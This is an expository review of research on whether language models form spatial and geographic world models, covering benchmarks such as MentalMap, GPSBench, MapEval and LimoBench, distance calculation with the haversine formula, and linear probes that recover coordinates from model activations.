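*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) varied the type of question instead of the size of the space. Its test, MentalMap, describes 100 computer-generated houses in eight languages and in a structured format without ordinary prose. The questions are arranged in six ascending levels. The table gives the English scores of two of the thirteen models, averaged over prompts with and without chain of thought. The level 5 scores include partial credit, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

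| Level | What the question requires | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recalling a stated fact about an object | 89% | 81% |
| 1 | Relating an object to one reference object | 83% | 99% |
| 2 | Combining the relations of several objects | 52% | 43% |
| 3 | Working out directions from another viewpoint | 26% | 29% |
| 4 | Updating the scene after something happens | 57% | 71% |
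| 5 | Writing out the scene as a network of objects and containers | 71% | 88% |

A level 3 question may ask a model to convert between a fixed direction and the direction as someone in the room would see it, or to work out what changes when that person turns. Pan and colleagues call the low scores at this level a "universal cliff". Whenever a model answered more than 40% of level 0 questions correctly in a given language, its level 3 score was less than half its level 0 score. They did not test GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash on the lower levels, so the size of the drop for those two models is unknown.

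Scores already drop steeply at level 2, where a model has to combine several objects but does not yet have to change viewpoint. Averaged over the eight languages, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score falls from 85% at level 1 to 37% at level 2 and 21% at level 3.

One of the level 3 tasks, a yes/no question about rotation, may not measure viewpoint. SmolLM2, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 100% on it in Arabic and Thai and at most 2% in every other language. It probably gave the same answer nearly every time in each language, and the correct answer can't have varied much either. But even when Pan and colleagues left this task out, level 3 scores were less than half of level 0 scores in 69 of 72 combinations of model and language.

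Chain of thought had opposite effects on different models. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's English score at level 3 from 10% to 43% (a gain of 32 points before rounding) and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points. Only the prompt differed, so DeepSeek's 10% understated what it could work out. It is less clear why Qwen2.5-7B got worse. At level 5, models must write a scene in JSON, a rigid data format, and at least part of the harm from chain of thought came from formatting errors, which concern only how a model reports its answer. When asked to reason first, eleven of the thirteen models produced valid JSON less often, and Mistral-7B's rate fell from 70% to 7%.

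Translation is another change of format. For the same houses, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 95% of level 0 questions correctly from the structured text and 89% in English, but only 46% in Arabic. Level 0 questions cover facts stated in the text, so the lower score in Arabic probably comes from errors in reading the description or phrasing the answer, not from spatial reasoning.

Pan and colleagues also tested at least three native speakers of each of the eight languages, who all scored 0% at level 3. The comparison with the models isn't fair, because the researchers chose harder questions for the human participants, did not let them take notes, and counted skipped questions as wrong. But people who can find their way around their own homes have some spatial model, so test conditions can produce a score of zero even in those who have one.

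### Misreading a grid

*Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on grids of text symbols, from 2 × 2 to 300 × 300, to see where errors arise. One task was to name the letters closest to and farthest from an X. GPT-4.1 got 76% right on the five smallest grids used for this task and 8% on the five largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy, without extended reasoning, fell from 96% to 40%.

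In an easier task, the models only had to say which quarter of the grid contained the X. Most errors began with a model misreading where the X was. The model then usually named the quarter that matched the wrong position, so its reasoning about left and right, or upper and lower, was sound.

Removing the spaces between the dots that filled the grid raised the scores. OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, combines each dot with the space after it, but can combine up to 32 unspaced dots into one token, which leaves far fewer tokens to count. In a word search, removing the spaces made scores fall faster as the grids grew, because the tokenizer merged neighbouring letters into arbitrary fragments. Changing the spacing can therefore raise or lower scores on a spatial test, even though every symbol keeps its row and column.

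Misreading doesn't explain all the errors. Bai and colleagues attribute about half of the errors in the distance task to mathematical mistakes, and they take such results as evidence of a "fundamental misunderstanding of spatial reasoning". That conclusion is too strong, because a model can get the arithmetic wrong even when it has the positions right.

In *FloorplanQA*, Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues (2025) described 2,000 room layouts with coordinates instead of drawings and asked 15 models eight questions about each. Average accuracy on distances and angles was 75% to 95% in generated rooms with rectangular furniture, but 35% to 60% in layouts adapted from more realistic 3D homes, where models often miscalculated the centres of irregular shapes. On tasks such as finding the shortest clear path or the largest free rectangle, average accuracy was mostly between 5% and 45%. Some of these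 failures were unfinished replies, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens in 30% to 50% of cases on larger layouts.

When Rodionov and colleagues converted the layouts from JSON to XML, another data format, accuracy changed by no more than about 3 points in the three models and three tasks they checked. So a change of format doesn't always affect accuracy much, but switching from JSON to XML only changes the punctuation around the same coordinates, a much smaller change than turning a list of connections into a drawing.

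Swapping furniture labels had a larger effect on one task, in which the model had to work out how far an object could move before it touched something. When the researchers exchanged labels such as "sofa" and "chair" without moving anything, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120B fell from 60.5% to 40%. They suspect that models sometimes used the shape that resembled a sofa instead of the one labelled "sofa". Questions about angles and lines of sight were unaffected, so the model could still read the layout. This is better evidence for the critics than the maze drawings, because the model seems to have relied on its expectations about furniture over positions that it could read.

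### Whether the format gap rules out a world model

Weijiang Li and colleagues conclude that language models do not develop robust spatial world models. Their evidence covers only part of that claim because they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. More capable models in those families, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were already available when the paper appeared in April 2026. Many of the models in MentalMap have 10 billion parameters or fewer, and the grid-size study used models that their developers had already replaced.

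They reason that a map of a maze should be equally useful however the model acquired it. This is true once the model has the map, but a model that misreads the drawing never forms an accurate one. Similarly, a person who can't read Thai will get lost following written Thai directions, however good their sense of direction.

Before asking for a route, an experimenter could check whether the model has read the maze correctly by asking which symbol is at column 2, row 1, or by having it rewrite the whole drawing as a list of connections. If the list is wrong, the model has misread the maze. If the list is right, and the model can find the way when given that list but not when given the drawing, then it has the information and fails to use it. Li and colleagues did not run this check. They acknowledge that they observed only behaviour, and that a model may represent a space internally without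 using that representation consistently.

The list results are also weak evidence that the models have internal world models. Gemini's 86% shows that it can follow connections through a small maze, but it could do that without representing where any cell lies. A model with a single usable map should be able to build it from either format and use it to answer questions about routes, distances and viewpoints. None of the models in these four studies demonstrated that ability.

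## What changes when distance is made explicit

To work out how far London is from Rome, a language model given only the cities' names has to recall where they are and then calculate the distance between them. If the question includes the coordinates, only the calculation is left. If it states the distance, as a road sign does, the model just has to read a number. Coordinates, maps, lists of connections and stated distances are all explicit representations, which put positions or distances in writing so that a model can look them up or calculate with them.

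Comparing a model's answers to these versions of a question can show whether its errors come from recalling positions or from calculating the distance. But many web pages give the distance between famous cities, so a model may recall that figure directly, without either step. This is much less likely for Djenné in Mali and Parbhani in India, a pair from one of the test sets described below.

### From coordinates to kilometres

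The haversine formula gives the great-circle distance between two points, which is the shortest distance along the surface of a sphere:

$$a = \sin^2\frac{\phi_2-\phi_1}{2} + \cos\phi_1 \cdot \cos\phi_2 \cdot \sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}, \qquad d = 2R\arcsin\sqrt{a}$$

Here $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the latitudes of the two points, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are their longitudes, and $R$ is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The first part combines the coordinates into a single number, $a$, and the second turns that number into the distance $d$. London lies at latitude 51.51° and longitude −0.13° (the minus sign means west), and Rome at 41.90° and 12.50°. The calculation then has six steps:

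1. Subtract the coordinates. The latitudes differ by 9.61° and the longitudes by 12.50 − (−0.13) = 12.63°.
2. Halve each difference, take the sine and square it. This gives 0.0070165 for latitude and 0.0120988 for longitude.
3. Multiply the longitude figure by the cosines of both latitudes: 0.62238 × 0.74431 × 0.0120988 = 0.0056047.
4. Add the latitude figure, which gives $a$ = 0.0126212.
5. Take the square root, 0.112344, and then its arcsine, 0.112582 radians.
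6. Double the result and multiply by 6,371 km. The distance is about 1,434.5 km.

The third step uses cosines because lines of longitude converge towards the poles. One degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator, 83 km at Rome's latitude and 69 km at London's.

A mistake is possible at every step, and some mistakes matter much more than others.

| Mistake | Resulting distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1,434.5 km |
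| Dropping the minus sign from London's longitude | 1,421 km |
| Placing Rome one degree too far north | 1,348 km |
| Leaving out the cosines | 1,767 km |
| Forgetting to double the result | 717 km |

Only the second mistake in the table, placing Rome too far north, is an error about a city's location. A model that makes it should also misjudge Rome's distance from other cities, in ways consistent with that wrong position. A model that leaves out the cosines may represent both cities' locations exactly and still overestimate the distance between them by 23%.

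### Calculating with the positions supplied

In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) tested 14 models on 17 tasks without tools. Nine tasks supply coordinates and need no knowledge of geography, while the other eight need some knowledge of real places. The prompt let the models show their working, but the researchers turned off or reduced the separate reasoning modes of most models that had them.

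When given coordinates, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on distance. The score is 100% minus the average percentage error, so its answers were off by about 0.1% on average, which would be 1.4 km between London and Rome. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well, and nine of the 14 models had an average error below 6%. The weakest, Qwen3-8B, was off by about 32%, which would be about 456 km between the same cities.

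The best models must have calculated the distances. The sample prompt gives the towns' names as well as their coordinates, so in principle a model could have remembered some distances. But the researchers drew the towns from a list of more than 18,000 places, and a model could hardly have memorized the distances between arbitrary pairs of them to within 0.1%.

Success at distance didn't carry over to every calculation with coordinates. GPT-5-mini scored 99.9% on distance but 0% on the area of a polygon drawn on the globe. Eight other models also scored 0% on area. In one case, GPT-4.1 named a suitable formula for the area between four places in Australia, but skipped most of the working and answered 2,200,000 km². The correct area was 371,518 km².

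Twelve of the 14 models scored lower on the coordinate tasks than on the geographic ones. The averages were 58% and 68%. The two groups contain different questions, so this gap doesn't show that coordinates made the questions harder. The coordinate tasks include spherical areas and conversions between mapping systems, while the geographic tasks include sorting cities by continent. The comparison does show that explicit numbers help only if the model can do the calculation the question needs. The two exceptions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were flagship reasoning models, and they scored higher on the coordinate tasks.

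A low score can also come from a faulty question. GPT-5-mini scored 99.8% on calculating the exact bearing from one point to another, but only 47% when it had to pick north, south, east or west from coordinates. In a printed example of the second task, the route runs from Kenya to Portugal and the answer key gives west. The standard bearing formula gives 321°, which is closer to north, so a model that calculates correctly could be marked wrong.

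### Recalling the positions

Truong and his co-authors also gave models the coordinates of a city and asked for its name. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 23%, and the average was about 7%. (GPT-5.1 scored either 2.5% or 12.9%, because two of the paper's tables swap its result with GPT-5-mini's.)

These scores are far below 99.9%, but many of the wrong answers were close. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country about 97% of the time. Given a point in Villanueva, Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, a city in the same province about 50 km away. The scoring gave no credit for this answer, though misplacing London or Rome by 50 km would change the calculated distance between them by at most 3.5%.

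Distance questions also require a model to get from names to positions, which is the reverse of naming a city from its coordinates. In another test, Truong and colleagues gave models a city's name and one of its coordinates and asked for the other. Only 8% of answers were within 0.1 degrees, or about 11 km of latitude. But the test was strict, and the places could be obscure. The paper's example is a San Diego at latitude 10.3°, which can't be the one in California.

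Models can do much better when asked to locate a landmark. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked two models 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in the centre of Innsbruck. GPT-4o's typical error was 268 metres and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 317 metres. Gemini's answers were tightly clustered, so its errors were similar in size and direction. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that better-known landmarks to the north biased the estimates towards them.

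A 300-metre error in the coordinates is negligible for the distance from Innsbruck to Rome, but it makes them useless for deciding which of two cafés is closer to the column.

Earlier models made much larger errors. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, asked for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA was off by 864 km on average when asked for a city's "geo-coordinates", and by 386 km when asked for its "latitude and longitude". The lower average covers fewer cities, because the second wording produced a usable answer for only 31% of them, compared with 89% for the first. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model answered for 99% of cities, and its average error rose to between 1,069 and 1,634 km. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the examples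 more or less forced the model to guess at cities it knew little about.

With errors like these, even a perfect calculation would give a poor answer to most distance questions. The failure would come from missing or inaccurate facts, at least for those cities.

GPSBench's regional results also suggest that recall and calculation are separate problems. Models named the right city in 14.7% of cases in North America but only 2.6% in South Asia, while their scores for calculating distances varied by less than nine points between regions. This fits the idea that recall depends on how often a place appears in the training text, whereas the haversine distance formula works the same way everywhere.

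### Adding coordinates to ordinary questions

Truong and his co-authors tested the effect of coordinates on GPT-4.1 by adding them to 22 questions about the direction from one city to another and changing nothing else. One question asks whether Toronto is northeast or northwest of Portland, Oregon. Toronto's latitude is 43.7°, which is south of Portland's 45.5°, but it is easy to assume the opposite because Canada is mostly north of the United States. GPT-4.1 answered nine of the 22 questions correctly with names alone and 14 with coordinates.

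Adding coordinates improved the model's answers on only two types of question. On questions that invite an assumption based on the country's position, its score rose from seven to ten out of ten. On questions that invite people to imagine two places as lined up, it rose from two to four out of four. The model got the remaining eight questions wrong with and without coordinates.

Truong and colleagues attribute these eight errors to deeper limits in spatial reasoning. That's hard to reconcile with their own finding that GPT-4.1 scored 97.5% at calculating bearings from coordinates. Random guessing between two options would get all eight wrong only about 0.4% of the time, so the errors had a systematic cause. The model may have defaulted to an intuitive answer instead of using the coordinates, or the questions or scoring may be flawed.

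They also added coordinates to 66 questions about places and routes from *MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.1's score rose from 76% to 82%, a difference of only four questions. Many questions about places, such as when a museum closes, don't depend on coordinates.

### Adding a calculator

The original MapEval study had already tested models that had coordinates but couldn't calculate reliably. It included 47 questions about straight-line distance and supplied the coordinates in the accompanying text, so the models did not need to recall any positions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered only 51% correctly.

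Dihan and colleagues then gave the models a tool that applied the haversine formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers rose from 24 to 40, for a score of 85%. All eleven models in the comparison improved, and GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 34% to 79%. The positions were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must have come from the calculation.

One question asks for the distance between the Eiffel Tower and Mont Saint-Michel, with options of 230, 250, 280 and 310 km. The formula gives 280 km. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated 284 km and chose the nearest option, and GPT-4o also chose 280 km. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer because it could not calculate the distance "without using external knowledge or tools". Gemma 2 9B also declined, saying it couldn't perform calculations.

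Gemini may have refused partly because the prompt required models to rely strictly on the supplied text "without using any external knowledge or assumptions", which on a cautious reading could rule out the haversine formula. The required format also put the chosen option's number before the explanation, so models that followed it had to choose before writing out any working. The 51% may therefore understate what the models could calculate under better conditions. In GPSBench, the final answer came after any working and the models were newer. Either difference could help explain the much higher scores there.

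Claude 3.5 Sonnet got seven of the 47 questions wrong even with the coordinates and a calculator for the formula. It still had to interpret each question, pass the right numbers to the calculator and use the result.

### Adding a database

*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on the streets of West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. Its main set has 70 questions, such as the cycling distance between two named buildings, or which five supermarkets are nearest to a certain school. Without tools, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%, and GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1%.

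The researchers then connected the models to Limo, a set of 12 tools for looking up places, measuring routes and searching a spatial database. GPT-6 Luna's score rose to 99.3%. It made an average of 2.7 tool calls per question and took about as long to answer as before, but cost 2.2 times as much.

Raising GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased its unaided score only from 3.1% to 4.3%, while the average time per question rose from about 6 seconds to 28. In the car wash puzzle, writing out the task helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it already had the fact it needed. But reasoning can't produce the address of a particular gym in West Lafayette if GPT-6 Luna never learned it.

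The models could score poorly unaided and still know something about the city, because the grading was strict. Coordinates had to be within 50 metres of the correct position, and route lengths had to be within 1%. Most of the Innsbruck answers described above would also have failed by that standard. GPT-6 Luna chose the correct compass direction out of eight in 20% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 40%. Models therefore seem to have at least a rough idea of where some places in the city lie in relation to others.

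Limo supplied both a database of positions and the road network and tools that do the geometry, so the jump to 99.3% doesn't show how much of the difficulty was in recall and how much was in calculation. The correct answers also came from the same map data and routing software that the tools used, so a model that chose the right tools and passed them the right places could hardly fail.

The tools had to match the question, though. GPT-6 Luna scored 0% on route questions when it used a rival set of tools that didn't include one for routes. It could write its own queries to a database of the city, but it couldn't use them to build a working substitute.

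The model was still needed to work out which place a user meant by a nickname or description, because the database has no entry for most such phrases. Choudhary and colleagues tested this with a separate set of 12 questions, using phrases such as "PMU" for the Purdue Memorial Union, which the map data lists as the Purdue Student Union. With Limo and low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Luna scored 95.8% on them.

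### Drawing a map before answering

In all of these experiments, the coordinates, calculator or database came from outside the model. A model can also write out its own map using only the information it already has.

*Thinking in Space* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions that compared the distances between objects in a video of an indoor space. The model got 46% right. When asked to place the objects on a 10 × 10 grid first and answer from that map, it got 56% right. With a 20 × 20 grid, it got 54%.

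The researchers also supplied a correct map in place of the model's own, which raised the score by 20 to 32 points, to at least 66%. All the scores are even whole numbers, which suggests that the test had only 50 questions. If so, the gain from the model's own map was five more correct answers, and chance could account for some of it.

Taken at face value, these figures point to three sources of error. The model's own map added no information beyond the video, so the first ten points came from using what the model had seen better. The further gain from the correct map suggests that the model had misplaced or overlooked some objects. Even with the correct map, it got at least a fifth of the questions wrong, so it also had trouble reading or comparing distances on a map.

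*MindCube* (2025) tested whether maps help models that see only a few still images of a scene. Some maps marked the position and direction of each camera view as well as the objects. According to *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2025), the test has three types of question, which require a model to piece together a scene from a turning viewpoint, imagine it from a new one, and work out where hidden objects are. These questions test position and viewpoint more than distance, so the results are only indirect evidence about distance questions.

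The large improvement here came from training a model to draw a map first and then reason from it, which raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 57.8% or 60.8%, depending on the version of the paper. Adding reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers, brought the total gain to between 23 and 33 points. Because training changes a model's parameters, the result shows that a model can learn to make and use such maps, but it doesn't show that the original model could already do so, as an improvement from a change of prompt might.

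### Whether a map outside the model counts

Defenders of world models can say that these gains prove the model already had the competence and lacked only the data. Critics can reply that the map is now outside the model, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model also has an internal one.

GPSBench gave GPT-5.1 the coordinates but not the haversine formula, so the ability to calculate distances on a sphere was the model's own. Any errors it makes with place names therefore can't be explained by an inability to do the geometry. But a model could do this calculation perfectly without knowing where a single city is, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.1 represents the positions of places internally.

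MapEval's calculator also does the geometry for the model, and Limo leaves the model little to do beyond understanding the question and choosing the tools. Choudhary and colleagues make the same point when they write that "grounding changes the model's role". GPT-6 Luna's score of 99.3% is therefore evidence that it can use a map, but it isn't evidence that the model has an internal map.

Limo's spatial database easily meets Marcus's definition of a world model, as does the address database he gives as an example. By his standard, GPT-6 Luna and Limo together have a usable world model of West Lafayette, because they draw on the database to answer new questions. Whether that database is "internal" depends on whether Limo counts as part of the system. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants correct answers, but a test of whether GPT-6 Luna has its own world model of the city has to be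 run without Limo.

Some critics infer from language models' errors on distance and spatial questions that training on text produces no internal map. That is a claim about the model itself, so it has to be tested without giving the model access to an external database.

The line between an internal and an external map is less clear when the prompt includes coordinates. To calculate the distance between two positions, the model has to represent both in its activations in some form. It therefore represents them internally for the length of that conversation, even though the information came from outside. This representation isn't persistent, so it doesn't meet Marcus's definition, but it isn't quite accurate to say that the map is outside the model.

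The critics' description fits least well when the model draws the map itself. When Gemini 1.5 Pro placed objects on a grid, it got their positions from its own processing of the video, and the grid only put them in a form that the model could refer back to. If the ten-point gain is real, the model had information about distances that it did not use when it answered directly.

The same method would work for cities. An experimenter could ask a model for the distance between two named places, then ask it to write both sets of coordinates from memory and calculate the distance from those, and finally have it repeat the calculation with the correct coordinates. If the direct answer is wrong but the model then writes accurate coordinates and reaches the right distance, it could recall the facts but failed to use them in its direct answer. If it instead writes inaccurate coordinates but calculates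 correctly from the true ones, the error came from the coordinates it recalled. If it gets the distance wrong even from the true coordinates, it can't do the calculation reliably.

Neither GPSBench nor LimoBench asked about the same pairs of places in all three ways. Missing facts are still the most likely explanation for the failures on West Lafayette's streets, because extra reasoning gave GPT-6 Luna room to write out any relevant facts it had learned, yet barely raised its score. The explanation is less certain for large cities. Even if a model wrote the wrong coordinates, that wouldn't settle the question, because its activations might encode more accurate positions than the ones it writes.

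## Geographic positions decoded from inside models

A model's written answers are indirect evidence of what it represents. Researchers can also use probing to look for geographic positions in its activations. A probe is a simple model that learns to predict a property, such as latitude, from activations. If the probe predicts accurately for places that were not in its training data, the activations must contain some information about where places are.

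### Training a probe on place names

Most current work on the subject starts from the 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark. They listed 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, and left out those whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Give a Llama-2 model the name of a place, such as "Caspian Sea".
2. Record the activations at the last token of the name, in one of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation). In the 7-billion-parameter version, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
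3. Set some of the places aside for testing.
4. Using the other places, find the weights that best convert each list into the correct latitude, and a second set of weights for longitude.
5. Apply these weights to the places set aside, and compare the predicted coordinates with the true ones.

The probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

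$$\hat{y} = b + w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_{4096}\, a_{4096}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted latitude, the $a$'s are the activations, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is a constant. The fitting method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first part sums the squared errors over the training places. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual training places.

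The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that gives every place the average latitude $\bar{y}$ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Even at an R² of 0.88, the errors are about a third as large as the spread of the places, because the square root of 1 − 0.88 is about 0.35.

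On places held out for testing, the linear probes reached an R² of 0.881 for the smallest Llama-2 model, 0.896 for the middle one and 0.911 for the largest. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe raised the largest model's score only to 0.926, so the linear probe recovered nearly as much. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting random tokens before the place name lowered the scores.

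Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the real world and not just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

They also raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the activations record only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn to output a latitude of 46 for anything in France and 36 for anything in Japan, which would put every French place near the centre of France. The model would supply only the country, and the probe would have learned the map from its training coordinates. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated how well such a predictor would do if it always had the right country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 models achieved.

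To test the objection, Gurnee and Tegmark trained new probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate places in that country. They measured error as the share of all places that the probe put closer to the target's true location than it put the target itself. Random predictions would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, since a model that also recorded which larger region a place belonged to, such as Scandinavia, could produce the same result.

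### Longitude on a round Earth

Predicting longitude as a single number creates a problem in the Pacific. Suva, the capital of Fiji, is at 178.4° east, and Apia, the capital of Samoa, is at 171.8° west. They are 9.8 degrees of longitude apart, but because the 180th meridian runs between them, their longitudes are written as 178.4 and −171.8, which differ by 350.2.

The haversine formula isn't affected, because the squared sine in it has the same value for 350.2 degrees as for 9.8. It puts the two cities about 1,150 km apart. But a linear probe is affected, because it outputs a weighted sum of activations, which tends to give similar longitudes to places with similar activations. If a model correctly represents Suva and Apia as neighbours, the probe can't easily output 178 for one and −172 for the other. A compromise at their midpoint would be about 3°, a longitude that runs through France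 and Nigeria. An accurate map inside the model may therefore lower a probe's score in this part of the world.

The solution is to predict a position on a globe, using three coordinates instead of two:

$$x = \cos\phi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\phi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\phi$$

As before, $\phi$ is latitude, $\lambda$ is longitude, and the Earth's radius is 1. The three Cartesian coordinates don't jump at the 180th meridian, so Suva and Apia have similar values for each.

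jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, trained such a probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places. On places set aside for testing, the average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. This is roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

That figure probably makes the map look better than it is, because jacob_drori first removed about 7,000 places for which the model had named the wrong country. The result also doesn't show that the model itself arranges places on a globe, because a probe that used only each place's country could assign three coordinates to France as easily as two.

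Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked more directly for the loop of longitude. They used a Google model that converts a text into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, mainly for search. They subtracted the embedding of the place at one end of a route from that of the place at the other end to get a direction, then ranked the places in between by how far along this direction they lay. This method requires no trained probe.

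They divided the world's well-known cities into three stretches and compared each ranking with the true west-to-east order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo to Manhattan, the stretch that crosses the date line.

If the embeddings just sorted the cities on the last stretch into an Asian half and an American half, with no order within either, τ would be only about 0.5. The embeddings therefore also reflect much of the order on each side of the Pacific. But three well-ordered stretches don't necessarily form one circle. Feuerstein and colleagues concluded only that the model "may be capturing a circular representation of longitude", and they are still working on a test that uses a circle instead of a line.

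### Positions that the prompt describes

Other studies probe for positions that a model can learn only from the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes recovered the relation from the model's activations almost perfectly.

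That alone shows little, because the sentence contains the word "above" and the relation is just as easy to read off the input. It doesn't count as evidence of a world model under Kenneth Li and his co-authors' tests.

How the relations combine is more interesting. Tehenan and colleagues added the average activations for "above" to those for "right" and compared the sum with the activations for "diagonally above and to the right". In a simplified summary of the activations, the two differed in direction by about 7 degrees when the test covered only two dimensions, and by about 28 degrees when it also covered "in front" and "behind". In the full activations, they differed by about 67 degrees in both cases. Some similarity is also to be expected because the longer phrase contains both of the shorter words. (The researchers could also change the direction that the model named by altering its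 activations, with success rates that varied widely between relations.)

The study excluded distance by design. At most, it shows that the model represents *above* and *left* in an orderly way, which wouldn't help the model determine whether the cup is 10 centimetres or 2 metres above the table.

### Geography in word statistics

A reader of jacob_drori's post replied that very simple models would probably produce a similar globe, because the names of nearby places tend to occur together in text. The reader cited *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, a 2009 paper in which Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using latent semantic analysis, a method that compares words by the documents they appear in. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh applied the same idea to Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

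Later methods produced static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it occurs with. "Sharp" has the same list in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Ruder's newsletter *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* responded to Gurnee and Tegmark by recalling the well-known result that subtracting the numbers for France from those for Paris and adding those for Italy should give a list closest to Rome's. Ruder found it unsurprising that Llama-2 encodes geography and asked for comparisons with these older models. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of the earlier work but objected that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

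Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word statistics can contain a map. They assume that how often two place names occur together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\, P_j\, C(d_{ij})$$

$P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of the two names, $P_{ij}$ is how often they occur close together, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the places. The factor $C$ is how often the names occur together divided by how often they would by chance. As an invented example, suppose two town names each appear in one passage in 10,000. By chance, both would appear in one passage in 100 million. If they actually share 50 passages in 100 million, $C$ is 50. For towns on different continents, $C$ might be close to 1.

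If $C$ falls steadily with distance, the value of $C$ for two towns determines how far apart they are. A full table of distances determines a map, except for its rotation and whether it is a mirror image. Static word embeddings are in effect a compressed version of the table of $C$ values. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the embeddings have a regular geometry from which a linear probe can read coordinates.

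Two towns don't have to appear in the same passage for their embeddings to reflect where they are. In another experiment, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months of the year. The embeddings of the months still formed a circle, because many other words vary with the seasons. Words that vary by region should similarly indicate where a town is. Barenholtz found that places farther east have embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places farther west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Southern places are closer to "dengue".

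One can draw opposite conclusions from these results. If a table of word statistics is obviously not a world model, then finding coordinates in a language model doesn't show that it has one either. Alternatively, the table may contain a crude map, and a language model may contain a better one learned from the same evidence. The Middle-earth study gives some support to the second reading, since Middle-earth's geography comes from the text of the novel. In either case, we need to know how much of Llama-2's apparent map is already in the word statistics.

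### Running the same probe on word embeddings

Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static embeddings in place of Llama-2's activations. He used the same places, training and test sets, and type of probe. For names with several words, he averaged the words' embeddings. Three standard sets of embeddings gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with about 0.88 for Llama-2-7B.

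Averaged word embeddings can't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate list of numbers, called an entity vector, for each Wikipedia article. Entity vectors are static too, but each one belongs to a place that someone has already identified. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. These places are somewhat easier than the rest. Pythia-2.8B is another language model, smaller than Llama-2-7B.

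| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Order within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Averaged word vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Entity vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
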